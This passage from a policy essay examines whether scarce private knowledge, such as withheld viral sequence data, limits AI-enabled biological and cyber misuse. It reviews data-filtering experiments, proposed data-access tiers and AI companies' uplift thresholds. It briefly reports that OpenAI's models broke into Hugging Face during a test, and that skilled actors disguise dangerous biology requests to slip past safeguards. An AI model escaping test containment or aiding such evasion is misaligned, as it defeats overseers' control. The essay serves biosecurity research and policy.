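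The cases are also well known partly because their outcomes were surprising. The young physicists apparently succeeded, and Aum failed despite its wealth. As with cyberattacks, the record leaves out people who gave up early, so a lack of know-how could have stopped many others even though Breivik succeeded.

The record of known cases may also leave out secret successes. The Arms Control Association notes that most of what is now known about the American and Soviet biological programmes emerged after 1991. Very little was known about them between 1972, when countries began signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, and 1989, when the first Soviet weapons scientist defected. A 1985 assessment of how hard such weapons were to make, if based on known cases, would have left out the Soviet programme, the largest in history.

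## Withholding virus data from biological AI models

Researchers can test how missing data affects an AI model by training two copies in the same way, leaving certain data out of one, and comparing what the two can do. Nobody can rerun a historical weapons programme to make a similar comparison. Experiments of this kind suggest that a shortage of virus data limits what biological AI models can do with viruses. But the withheld data were public, so they were scarce only within the experiments.

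### What the models learn from

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, and a genome as a string of DNA or RNA letters. AI models learn from these strings much as chatbots learn from text. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, is trained to predict hidden letters in proteins, without labels for what any protein does. But evolution tends to weed out proteins that don't work, so the patterns that help predict the letters also carry information about what works. If a mutation makes the model rate a protein as very unlikely, there is a fair chance that it damages the protein.

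Biology, unlike mathematics, has few established rules that a program can apply. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies therefore expect biological AI to keep learning patterns from large datasets.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity policy, divides the training data into sequences, structures (the shapes that proteins fold into) and functional data. Most sequence and structure databases are public. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as sequences and structures, so functional data seem most likely to be a bottleneck.

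That could change if models learn to predict functional data the way Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that researchers had worked out in laboratories, and it can now predict hundreds of millions more.

Leaving data out of a model's training can show how much the model depends on them. Suppose one model is trained on no viral proteins and another on many. If both predict the behaviour of viral proteins equally well, the missing data weren't a bottleneck. If the first does worse on viral proteins but just as well on all others, the missing data were at least part of a bottleneck. The comparison with other proteins matters because a model trained on less data might be worse at everything.

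### ESM3 and Evo 2

The developers of two well-known models left virus data out of training as a safeguard. EvolutionaryScale removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of ESM3-open, the smaller, downloadable version of its protein model ESM3. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA and RNA letters, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

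Both models then did badly on tests involving viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that ESM3-open became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 was poor at predicting the fitness (roughly, how well a variant functions and reproduces) of viruses that infect humans.

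The Evo 2 result is weaker evidence than it looks. No published version of Evo 2 was trained on the excluded genomes from the start, so we can't compare its performance with and without them. It might have made these predictions poorly either way. The ESM3 result includes that comparison, but it doesn't show whether a larger model could make up for the missing data.

Few developers take even this precaution. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI review of about 370 biological models, which found that fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications described any safeguard, whether data filtering, access controls or safety tests. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins and one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios (in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that developers have to make their "best guess" about which data are risky because no experts have advised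 them.

### The same model with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute, have now made the comparison at five model sizes. They trained models with the ESM-2 design from scratch at 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). At each size, they trained one model on a large public collection of proteins and others on the same collection with viral proteins removed.

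The widest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them, which came to 4.8 percent of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 percent. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so filtering the data did not shorten training.

The researchers then gave the models three kinds of test.

| Test | Effect of the widest filters on viral proteins | Effect on other proteins |
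|---|---|---|
| Guess hidden letters in a protein | Worse on average at every size, with larger losses in larger models | No meaningful change |
| Rank mutations by their effect | Significantly worse only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters | Almost no change |
| Predict which distant parts of a protein touch | 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points worse from 150 million parameters up | Slightly better at three of the five sizes |

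The mutation test is the most informative about how data and model size combine. It compares the model's ranking of mutations with a ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins.

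The filtered models therefore got 36 percent of the benefit of scale on viral proteins (95 percent interval, 13 to 60 percent) and 99 percent on non-viral proteins (96 to 103 percent).

This is about as close as anyone has come to a controlled test of how a scarce input limits a capability. If scale were useless without the data, as the min model in the earlier example would predict, the filtered models would have gained nothing from it. If scale could replace the data completely, they would have gained as much as the others. The result lies in between and looks most like the multiplying model, with model size in place of general skill. The same data helped more as the models improved, with the viral proteins adding almost nothing to the smallest model's performance but 0.124 to the largest's.

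But a model with 3 billion parameters is small by current standards, and five model sizes are too few to tell whether the pattern continues in larger ones. The filtered models also kept improving, so a filter like this slows progress on viral proteins but doesn't stop it.

### Where the losses fell

Losses varied widely between virus families, which an average over all viruses doesn't show. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77 percent of the loss on the hidden-letter test. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss in the mutation test. Its score there fell by an average of 0.342 over six sets of measurements, which together made up more than half of the total loss over all 31 viral sets. On the other 25, the average loss was about 0.07, and for some families it was close to zero.

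Filtering reduced performance most on retroviruses, probably because the unfiltered models were best at them. Those models were poor at many other virus families, so there seems to have been little for filtering to remove.

In the two largest models, filtering also hurt predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable. This may be because stability depends mostly on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn about it from non-viral proteins, while fitness depends more on what the virus has to do. General knowledge can apparently make up for some of the missing data, but less well for predicting fitness, which would matter more to someone who wanted to cause harm.

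At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but caused only 1.6 times the loss on the hidden-letter test. When the researchers removed only some viruses, performance fell largely on the families they had removed. So a model doesn't seem to learn much about one viral family from the others, which means it may be possible to protect a small amount of data and leave the rest open.

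Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. They also tested only one design, ESM-2, which is weaker on viral proteins than several other models. Other designs may depend less on their training data. But they trained for less than a third as many steps as ESM-2's original developers did, and the gap was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made the effect of filtering larger.

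### From a benchmark score to harm

Maiwald and colleagues write that their tests measure capability on viral proteins, "not the ability to cause harm", and that no benchmark yet relates the two for models of this kind. A fall of 0.124 in a ranking score therefore doesn't show whether the chance of a pandemic is lower, or by how much.

The mutation test checks whether a model can rank changes to a protein in roughly the same order as a particular laboratory measurement does. A protein may behave differently in that measurement than a whole virus does in an infected person. Someone would also have to make the virus, and the novices in Active Site's trial had trouble with much simpler work. Better predictions are most useful to the few people who can already do the rest of the work, and those people are probably the most dangerous.

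An average score can overstate or understate how well filtering works. Most of the measured loss came from retroviruses, so a filtered model might score much lower overall and still be nearly as good on some family that worries biosecurity experts more. A small average loss could also include a large loss on the few predictions that matter. To judge a safeguard, a developer would need results for the viruses and properties of most concern, but publishing those results in detail might help attackers. As a precaution, Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the code and data that would let others undo the filtering.

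Defenders also want the ability that these scores measure. A vaccine developer may need to know which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine, so a model that is worse at predicting them is less useful to defenders as well as attackers.

### Why the data have to be unpublished

Maiwald and colleagues found that someone who has the removed data can cheaply restore nearly all of a filtered model's lost performance. Most viral protein sequences are public.

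AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the institute's own summary of the study, says that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to let anyone download a model. That reason is weak when anyone can also download the data that was filtered out. Filtering still helps against people who wouldn't know how to use that data, or wouldn't bother. It is also more effective for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because outsiders can't retrain it.

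Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing the data out of their estimate of what it would cost to undo the filter. That is fair for public sequences, but for unpublished measurements it would be the main cost, since an attacker would have to steal them or repeat the experiments. So private knowledge can limit what people do with biological AI only if it consists of data that researchers haven't released yet. Esvelt's argument against publishing lists of dangerous viruses also relies on withholding information before it becomes public.

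Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, Yassif argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models don't exist yet. Yassif thinks trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile, and could harm research and the public health systems that use the data.

The main gap in this argument is that Maiwald and colleagues removed sequences, whereas the proposals for new controls focus mainly on functional data. Their result shows that a model must be trained on a viral family's sequences to do well on that family, but not how much more it would gain from measurements of what those sequences do. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that add and remove particular kinds of data, and they describe their own categories as hypotheses.

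### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues made the most developed proposal in February 2026. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels of laboratories, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern | Open to everyone |
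| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed and logged |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species or avoid detection | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

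The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In a companion article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) likewise call for restrictions on only "a narrow set of pathogen data" and say governments should reassess the restrictions regularly.

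At the two highest levels, researchers would work in what the proposal calls a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff or software would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use patient records this way, for example in England's OpenSAFELY system. But nobody has run large-scale AI training in such an environment. Small laboratories also couldn't afford to build one, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one.

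An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. Unlike many existing American rules on risky research, these would bind private companies as well as people with government grants.

This proposal fits the evidence fairly well, because it controls data before they are published and leaves most science alone. Level 1 seems the weakest part. A new sequence from a well-studied viral family adds little to the many already public, so restricting it would cause inconvenience and provide almost no protection. A sequence from a previously undescribed family could be worth restricting, because Maiwald and colleagues' models learned little about one family from another.

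The definitions are also a problem. Current policy requires scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues consider too vague to apply consistently, yet their own levels 1 to 4 use the same words. They expect the Board to replace this wording with precise rules about viral families and amounts of data, but writing those rules is the hardest part of the job. The American experts who argued over the bird flu papers couldn't agree on whether one finished paper was dangerous, and under this proposal a scientist would have to classify data before seeing any.

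### Costs, outbreaks and models that need less data

Scientists have reason to fear delays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already restricts access to individuals' genetic data, and its committees can take months to decide on a request. Researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Deadlines and an appeals process should help, but only if somebody funds enough staff to meet the deadlines.

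Researchers also push back against restrictions, sometimes successfully. Google DeepMind at first let outside researchers use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. After heavy criticism, it released the program's code and gave academics the trained model on request. The critics had a good case, because the model is used mainly for drug discovery and basic biology. The same pressure could weaken controls on more sensitive data.

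Outbreaks are the hardest case because laboratories around the world need to share data on a new virus within days, just when the data are likely to be most sensitive. The exemption that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would avoid the delay if someone can invoke it quickly. But data released during an outbreak stay public after it ends, so the exemption would permanently open up data on viruses that have just been shown to be capable of causing an epidemic. I think that is the right choice, since the benefit of fast sharing is certain and the misuse is speculative. However, the system would then mainly protect knowledge about viruses that haven't yet caused outbreaks.

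Other countries could also publish what the United States restricts. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

Bloomfield and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, that models may manage with sequences alone. For example, ESM-2's main training included no functional data, yet the unfiltered models still got better at ranking mutations as they grew.

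The filtered models improved on viral proteins without having seen any, so some knowledge carries over from other proteins. But it carried over least for fitness, and even the unfiltered models seem to have learned little about some protein families. At this scale, restricted functional data would probably still give a model something it couldn't infer without it. A single good new model could change this conclusion, which is a reason to repeat the experiment regularly and to avoid building a permanent bureaucracy on today's result.

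Developers are also starting to train models on synthetic data, biological data that another AI model has generated. If a model trained inside a secure environment produced such data and the data leaked, the leak might reveal part of what the environment was meant to protect. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a central government office's data standards to cover synthetic data too. Bloomfield and colleagues would stop anyone from removing a model trained on the most hazardous material from the environment.

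### Policy in late 2026

The United States has no general system for controlling access to pathogen data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no federal framework covered biological AI models or the misuse risks of their training data. Judd (2026) explains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, that the rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, many of which are public. By contrast, American law classifies much of the information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists.

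The bills before Congress are mostly about making data more useful. The Web of Biological Data Act, which senators from both parties introduced on June 11, would have the Department of Energy create a single point of access to biological data. The Senate text requires "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls". The bill's sponsors mainly talk about medical breakthroughs and competition with China, but also mention protecting sensitive data, in *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource*, a press release from NSCEB, the congressional commission behind the idea. By August the bill had not moved past introduction, according to a tracker kept by the American Institute of Physics.

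Pooling data could make misuse easier if the controls are poor. Judd warns that a combined collection gives attackers a single target, and that records that are harmless separately may reveal something sensitive about a pathogen when combined. Judd proposes leaving the data with the agencies that hold it and letting approved researchers search across all the collections. Users would need little or no vetting for most of the data.

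Other bills deal with standards and security. The *AI Ready Bio Data Standards Act*, a bill from March, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, define when federally funded biological data are ready for AI and write cybersecurity guidance for them (Congress.wiki, 2026). In September a bipartisan group proposed that CISA do more to protect biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data from hackers, according to *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber defenses for biotech* (Starks, 2026). That would help protect existing secrets but wouldn't determine which data should be secret.

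The government has done more to limit the creation of data. In January 2025 it restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly to make it harder for rival countries to produce large biological datasets. In July 2026 it adopted a policy that bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly, experiments that risk giving a biological agent harmful new properties. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice announcing the policy, gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance but doesn't mention access to data. If the ban works, federally funded laboratories will produce fewer of the most sensitive measurements, but the ban doesn't cover privately funded work.

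Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose building on the system that NIH uses for human genetic data, in which researchers need a committee's approval to use riskier data and can use the riskiest only on a remote computer. They also want AI developers to disclose which categories of biological data they train on, and they want accredited researchers to be able to get sensitive data quickly.

Some proposals would control the models as well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a framework that NTI published in January, which sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. The framework sets stricter checks on users for riskier tools and for anyone who wants a full copy of a model. In May, OpenAI voluntarily limited its life-science model GPT-Rosalind to vetted biodefence organisations and to the American and allied governments. In Europe, a draft law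 from December 2025 would set up an advisory group to monitor biological AI models and warn about dangerous ones.

Controls on data are well behind the screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA check what customers are asking for. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum for mandatory screening to national security concerns in both parties and support from the industry itself. More than 100 researchers called for controls on data in general terms after a 2025 conference, though that is not the same as endorsing the five levels. No comparable industry supports these controls, and many of the scientists who would have to follow them built their careers on open data.

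## What this means for threat models and uplift evaluations

Restricting data is worthwhile only if a shortage of that data holds attackers back. Threat models are supposed to identify such bottlenecks, and uplift evaluations can then measure whether AI removes them. But most published evaluations measure only how much skill AI adds, so their results apply only to some attackers.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

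Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually systematic search for bottlenecks. The researchers started with records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. From these and other incident data, they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, and divided each into stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying something.

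DeepMind then used Mandiant's records of past break-ins and experts' estimates for historical cases to find the stages that required the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers. It treated these stages as bottlenecks and chose tests to show whether AI made them less demanding. The idea was to track the resources needed for a fixed set of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

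In tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40 percent of tasks such as avoiding detection, but at only 6 percent of those that involved exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI was mainly making attackers faster and letting them attack more targets. That conclusion is now out of date, but scoring each bottleneck separately is still a good idea, because the overall score of 22 percent hides the large difference between them.

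Cost is a good measure of how hard something is to get when an attacker can get it by working longer. It works less well for private knowledge, such as a password or a plant drawing, because the cost depends mostly on who wants it. An employee may already have it, while an outsider may be unable to get it however much they spend. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind gave the model details about the environment it was attacking. Their results don't show how much those details helped, although some challenges tested how well the model gathered information for itself (it succeeded 11 percent of the time).

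### The CSIS proposal

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) would have evaluators name the attacker before they measure anything. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno, proposes that every evaluation should state:

- the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what that actor already has
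- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human help and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders.

Musheno pictures each actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which the harmful outcome becomes feasible. Money, expertise, materials and access are rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones. For example, researchers recently used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. But these researchers were experts with a laboratory, DNA synthesis and specially adapted models, and the same models would have helped a novice much less.

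The ladder wrongly suggests that every new rung brings the actor closer to succeeding. Someone who needs a password to enter a network is no closer to getting in after AI has improved their code. The list of metrics avoids this mistake because it requires evaluators to identify the particular bottleneck. It would be more useful if they also had to record whether the actor has the necessary private knowledge, lacks it, or could get it from the model.

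### Whom the companies' thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contain the main published capability thresholds for misuse, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

| Threshold | Actor | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not mentioned |
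| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The team lacks rare know-how, and the model might replace it |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, "Critical" | An expert, or a model that needs no human | The expert may have some, and the model helps create a new threat |
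| OpenAI: cyberattacks, "High" | Nobody in particular | The model might find hidden flaws |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks, "Critical" | A model that needs no human | The model might find zero-days in many well-defended systems |
| Google DeepMind: biological and similar weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Nobody in particular | Not mentioned |

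The thresholds for known weapons are about novices' lack of skill. They seem to be based on the assumption that whatever a novice needs to know is public or already in the model. None of the thresholds in the table describes an insider at the target.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to the claim about private knowledge. It applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, which Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind perhaps a few hundred experts worldwide, so their know-how is private by the definition used here. Anthropic therefore accepts that private knowledge is the bottleneck for these weapons and tests whether AI can replace it.

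The wording is recent. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that would substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Its history of the policy dates the latest revision to May 2026 and says the revision tracks the threat of concern better (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors.

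Under the new wording, Anthropic judged in June that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but thought a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On the older wording, as The Next Web reports it, that model would probably have crossed it. Anthropic restricted the model's help with sensitive biology anyway. Still, a model can let a team manage with one leading specialist instead of five and remain below a threshold based on full substitution.

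In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives much the same reasons. These weaknesses offer more protection against some teams than others. A team of recent graduates might follow the model's mistakes for months, whereas a state programme with one experienced specialist might catch them.

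The evidence behind these decisions depends heavily on expert opinion. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help with catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes this dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

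For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran planning exercises in which 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. No team has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) quotes these results and agrees that the model doesn't cross the threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it.

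A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help, so an attacker using it doesn't need to know of the flaws beforehand. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can also reach the level by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish, so the announcement doesn't establish that Astra finds zero-days this well. Even so, a threat model now needs a good reason to count attackers' ignorance of hidden flaws as a firm barrier.

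The companies also measure from different starting points. OpenAI compares novices using its model with people who have 2021 tools, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI of 2023. Measuring from a fixed date shows how much danger AI has added since then. CSIS wants to know what a new model adds to the tools an actor has today, which may be little if a similar model is already free to download. Both measurements are useful, but a company that reports one as the other will mislead people.

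### Why one uplift figure is not enough

A novice usually lacks both skill and private knowledge, so AI that supplies only skill may not be enough. An expert outsider has the skill and gains most from AI that finds missing facts. An insider has the facts and may lack only the skill, so ordinary help with programming could make an attack possible. A state can hire experts and steal secrets, so AI might mainly save it time or let it run more projects at once.

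Most uplift trials recruit novices, but the known cases of worrying use involve experts too. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A biosecurity expert who reviewed the findings before publication told The New York Times that they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

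Five cases can't show how common such people are. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn in *The PPOu Framework* that people who misuse AI try to hide it, which biases any sample of observed cases. Such a sample may well miss experts more often than novices. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic is also concerned that its models could speed up existing state weapons programmes.

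### A two-by-two trial

Researchers could measure the effect of private knowledge directly by varying both it and access to AI. They would randomly assign participants to receive AI access, a packet of inside information, both, or neither. The information would be a harmless stand-in, invented for the trial so that it could not be in any model's training data.

Suppose the task is to restart a simulated bottling plant. Some participants get a packet that explains which switch controls which machine and how this plant names its equipment. Everyone else gets a packet of the same length about bottling plants in general, so that extra reading or encouragement doesn't explain any difference in results. A biological version could use unpublished measurements of a harmless enzyme.

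The percentages below are invented, but each pattern would mean something different.

| No packet, no AI | No packet, AI | Packet, no AI | Packet, AI | What the pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% | AI helps only people who have the inside information |
| 2% | 8% | 20% | 80% | AI multiplies everyone's chances by four, but outsiders still rarely succeed |
| 5% | 60% | 55% | 65% | AI finds the information or a way to do without it |
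| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | The information doesn't matter, and skill was the bottleneck |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% | The information matters, and AI adds nothing |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | Something else is stopping people, or the task is too hard |

The top row shows the strong form of the claim. If researchers gave nobody the packet, they would report no uplift, which is correct for outsiders. If they gave it to everyone, they would report that AI makes success 3.5 times as likely, which is correct for insiders. For a mixed group of 95 outsiders and five insiders, the average uplift would be about 1.4, which doesn't match the uplift for either outsiders or insiders.

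The top two rows look similar if researchers report only percentage points. AI adds 50 points for insiders and none for outsiders in the top row, and 60 and 6 in the second. The ratios are easier to tell apart, because AI leaves outsiders' chances unchanged in the top row but quadruples them in the second. Researchers should therefore publish all four success rates.

Telling these two patterns apart would take a large trial, because few people succeed without the packet. Researchers would need about 200 people in each of the two groups without the packet to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 8 percent. Those two groups alone would have more than twice as many people as Active Site's whole laboratory trial. The groups with the packet would need only about ten people each to detect a rise from 20 to 80 percent. A trial of this size would cost far less with a computer task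 than with a laboratory task.

The third row needs a closer look at how participants succeeded. If AI worked out the plant's layout, the information was easier to obtain than its owner thought. If AI found a way to restart the plant without knowing the layout, hiding the layout wouldn't have helped. The participants' conversations with the model should show which happened.

The trial's design can also decide its result in advance. If participants have no way to discover the layout, AI can't discover it either, so secrecy will look effective whatever the model's abilities, while a layout that is easy to guess will make secrecy look useless. Researchers would first have to time skilled people trying to find the information, then choose a stand-in about as hard to find as the real information.

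Each kind of private knowledge needs its own trial, because one stand-in can't represent every secret. AI might work out a plant's layout from its naming conventions but be unable to guess a random password. Novices and specialists also need separate trials. If specialists do well without AI and novices do badly even with the packet, pooling their results would hide both facts.

### Secrets that do not last

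An evaluator can underestimate risk by treating secrecy as a lasting safeguard. The threat model may list a hidden flaw or an unpublished measurement as something the attacker can't get, and nobody rechecks that assumption when a better AI model arrives. In Xint's test, AI went from missing a Chrome flaw to finding it easily within eight months. An assessment that relied on that flaw staying hidden could have been out of date before its next annual review.

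A threat model that treats private knowledge as a barrier to misuse should include a date and a test for that claim. This also applies to tacit knowledge, a barrier that Brent and McKelvey distrust. For each private input, modelers could record who has it, how an outsider might get it, and when someone last tried to find it with the best available AI.

Evaluators can run such tests without using live secrets. For software, they can give a model an old version of a program and see whether it finds flaws that became public after the model's training ended. For biological data, they can withhold measurements of something harmless and see how well the model predicts them. A poor result would support relying on secrecy until the next model, though a better set-up might still have found the answer.

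### Uplift on steps that do not hold anyone back

Evaluators can also overestimate risk by measuring a step that wasn't holding the attacker back. Suppose an attack on a plant takes 230 days: 10 to plan, 200 to learn how the plant works and 20 to carry out. If AI makes planning ten times as fast, the whole attack still takes 221 days, a speedup of only 4 percent. If AI instead halves the time it takes to learn about the plant, the total falls to 130 days, which is almost 1.8 times as fast.

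In general, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and AI makes it *x* times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/x}$$

Even if AI made planning instantaneous, the attack would still take 220 days. The formula assumes that the attacker eventually completes every step, one after another. If the attacker can never find out how the plant works, faster planning makes no difference.

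As an example from biology, CSIS cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Active Site's trial, however, found no significant effect on completing laboratory work. The two studies set different tasks, so the first result doesn't show a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of making a virus.

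Uplift on an easy step can still matter. It may encourage more people to begin, or free up time for a skilled attacker to look for the missing secret. A step that holds back one actor may also be easy for another. The figure of 4.7 might be about right for someone who has excellent laboratory technique but doesn't know how to write a plan, though such people may not exist.

### Testing with classified or hazardous information

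The most realistic test of inside information would use real inside information, but that is often a bad idea. If evaluators give a model real plant drawings or restricted measurements, they may end up in the model's logs or on a developer's computers. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows that a test may not stay contained. CSIS argues that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks and, after such containment failures, shouldn't try to.

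Grading the answers can be a problem too. Someone without a security clearance may not know whether a model's statement about a weapon is correct, and an official who confirms it reveals a secret. Publishing a model's score on such questions could also show an attacker which model to use.

Governments and companies have found a partial solution for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. According to Anthropic's 2025 system cards, the agency shares only high-level results and guidance with the company, which doesn't publish them. This arrangement lets Anthropic act on a warning without learning the secret information behind it.

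The agency and Anthropic also built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear topics. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to write artificial conversations for testing. In early tests, the filter distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy. Neither side had to hand over its most sensitive material, which for Anthropic included users' real conversations.

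This arrangement depends on trust, since outsiders can't check whether the tests were hard enough or whether the company responded properly. An independent reviewer with a clearance could read the full results and publish a judgment without the details. Goldstein and Sastry suggested in 2024 that one outside body could vet testers for all the companies and set rules for hazardous information. CSIS wants Congress to fund secure test networks, controlled biological facilities and access for independent evaluators.

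Harmless stand-ins and classified tests would work best together. Researchers could run the two-by-two trial in public with invented information, and cleared staff could then check whether the results hold in a few cases with real information. If they don't, the staff could say whether the stand-in was too easy or too hard without revealing why.

### Protecting private inputs directly

Most of the companies' safeguards act on the model, by refusing requests or blocking accounts. They don't stop an attacker who uses another developer's downloadable model. Protecting the private input works whatever model the attacker has, and it matters more as skill spreads, if attackers need both that input and skill. CSIS likewise recommends directing safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening.

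The right protection for software flaws is usually to find and fix them. For a utility, it is to change passwords, keep plant drawings off the office network and ask contractors not to give every customer the same layout. For new pathogen data, it could be access controls such as the proposed data levels.

Rare know-how is the hardest to protect because the people who have it can change jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. Such a programme would still make sense if the main barrier to new weapons is that only a few hundred specialists have the necessary skills, but it would matter less once AI could do what those specialists do.

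Restricting information also hinders defenders. Repair crews need plant drawings in an emergency, and vaccine researchers need data on dangerous viruses. Officials should therefore have some evidence that lacking the information holds attackers back before they restrict it. The two-by-two trial could provide that evidence. If the packet made no difference, as in the fourth row of the table, restricting that kind of information would mostly inconvenience defenders.

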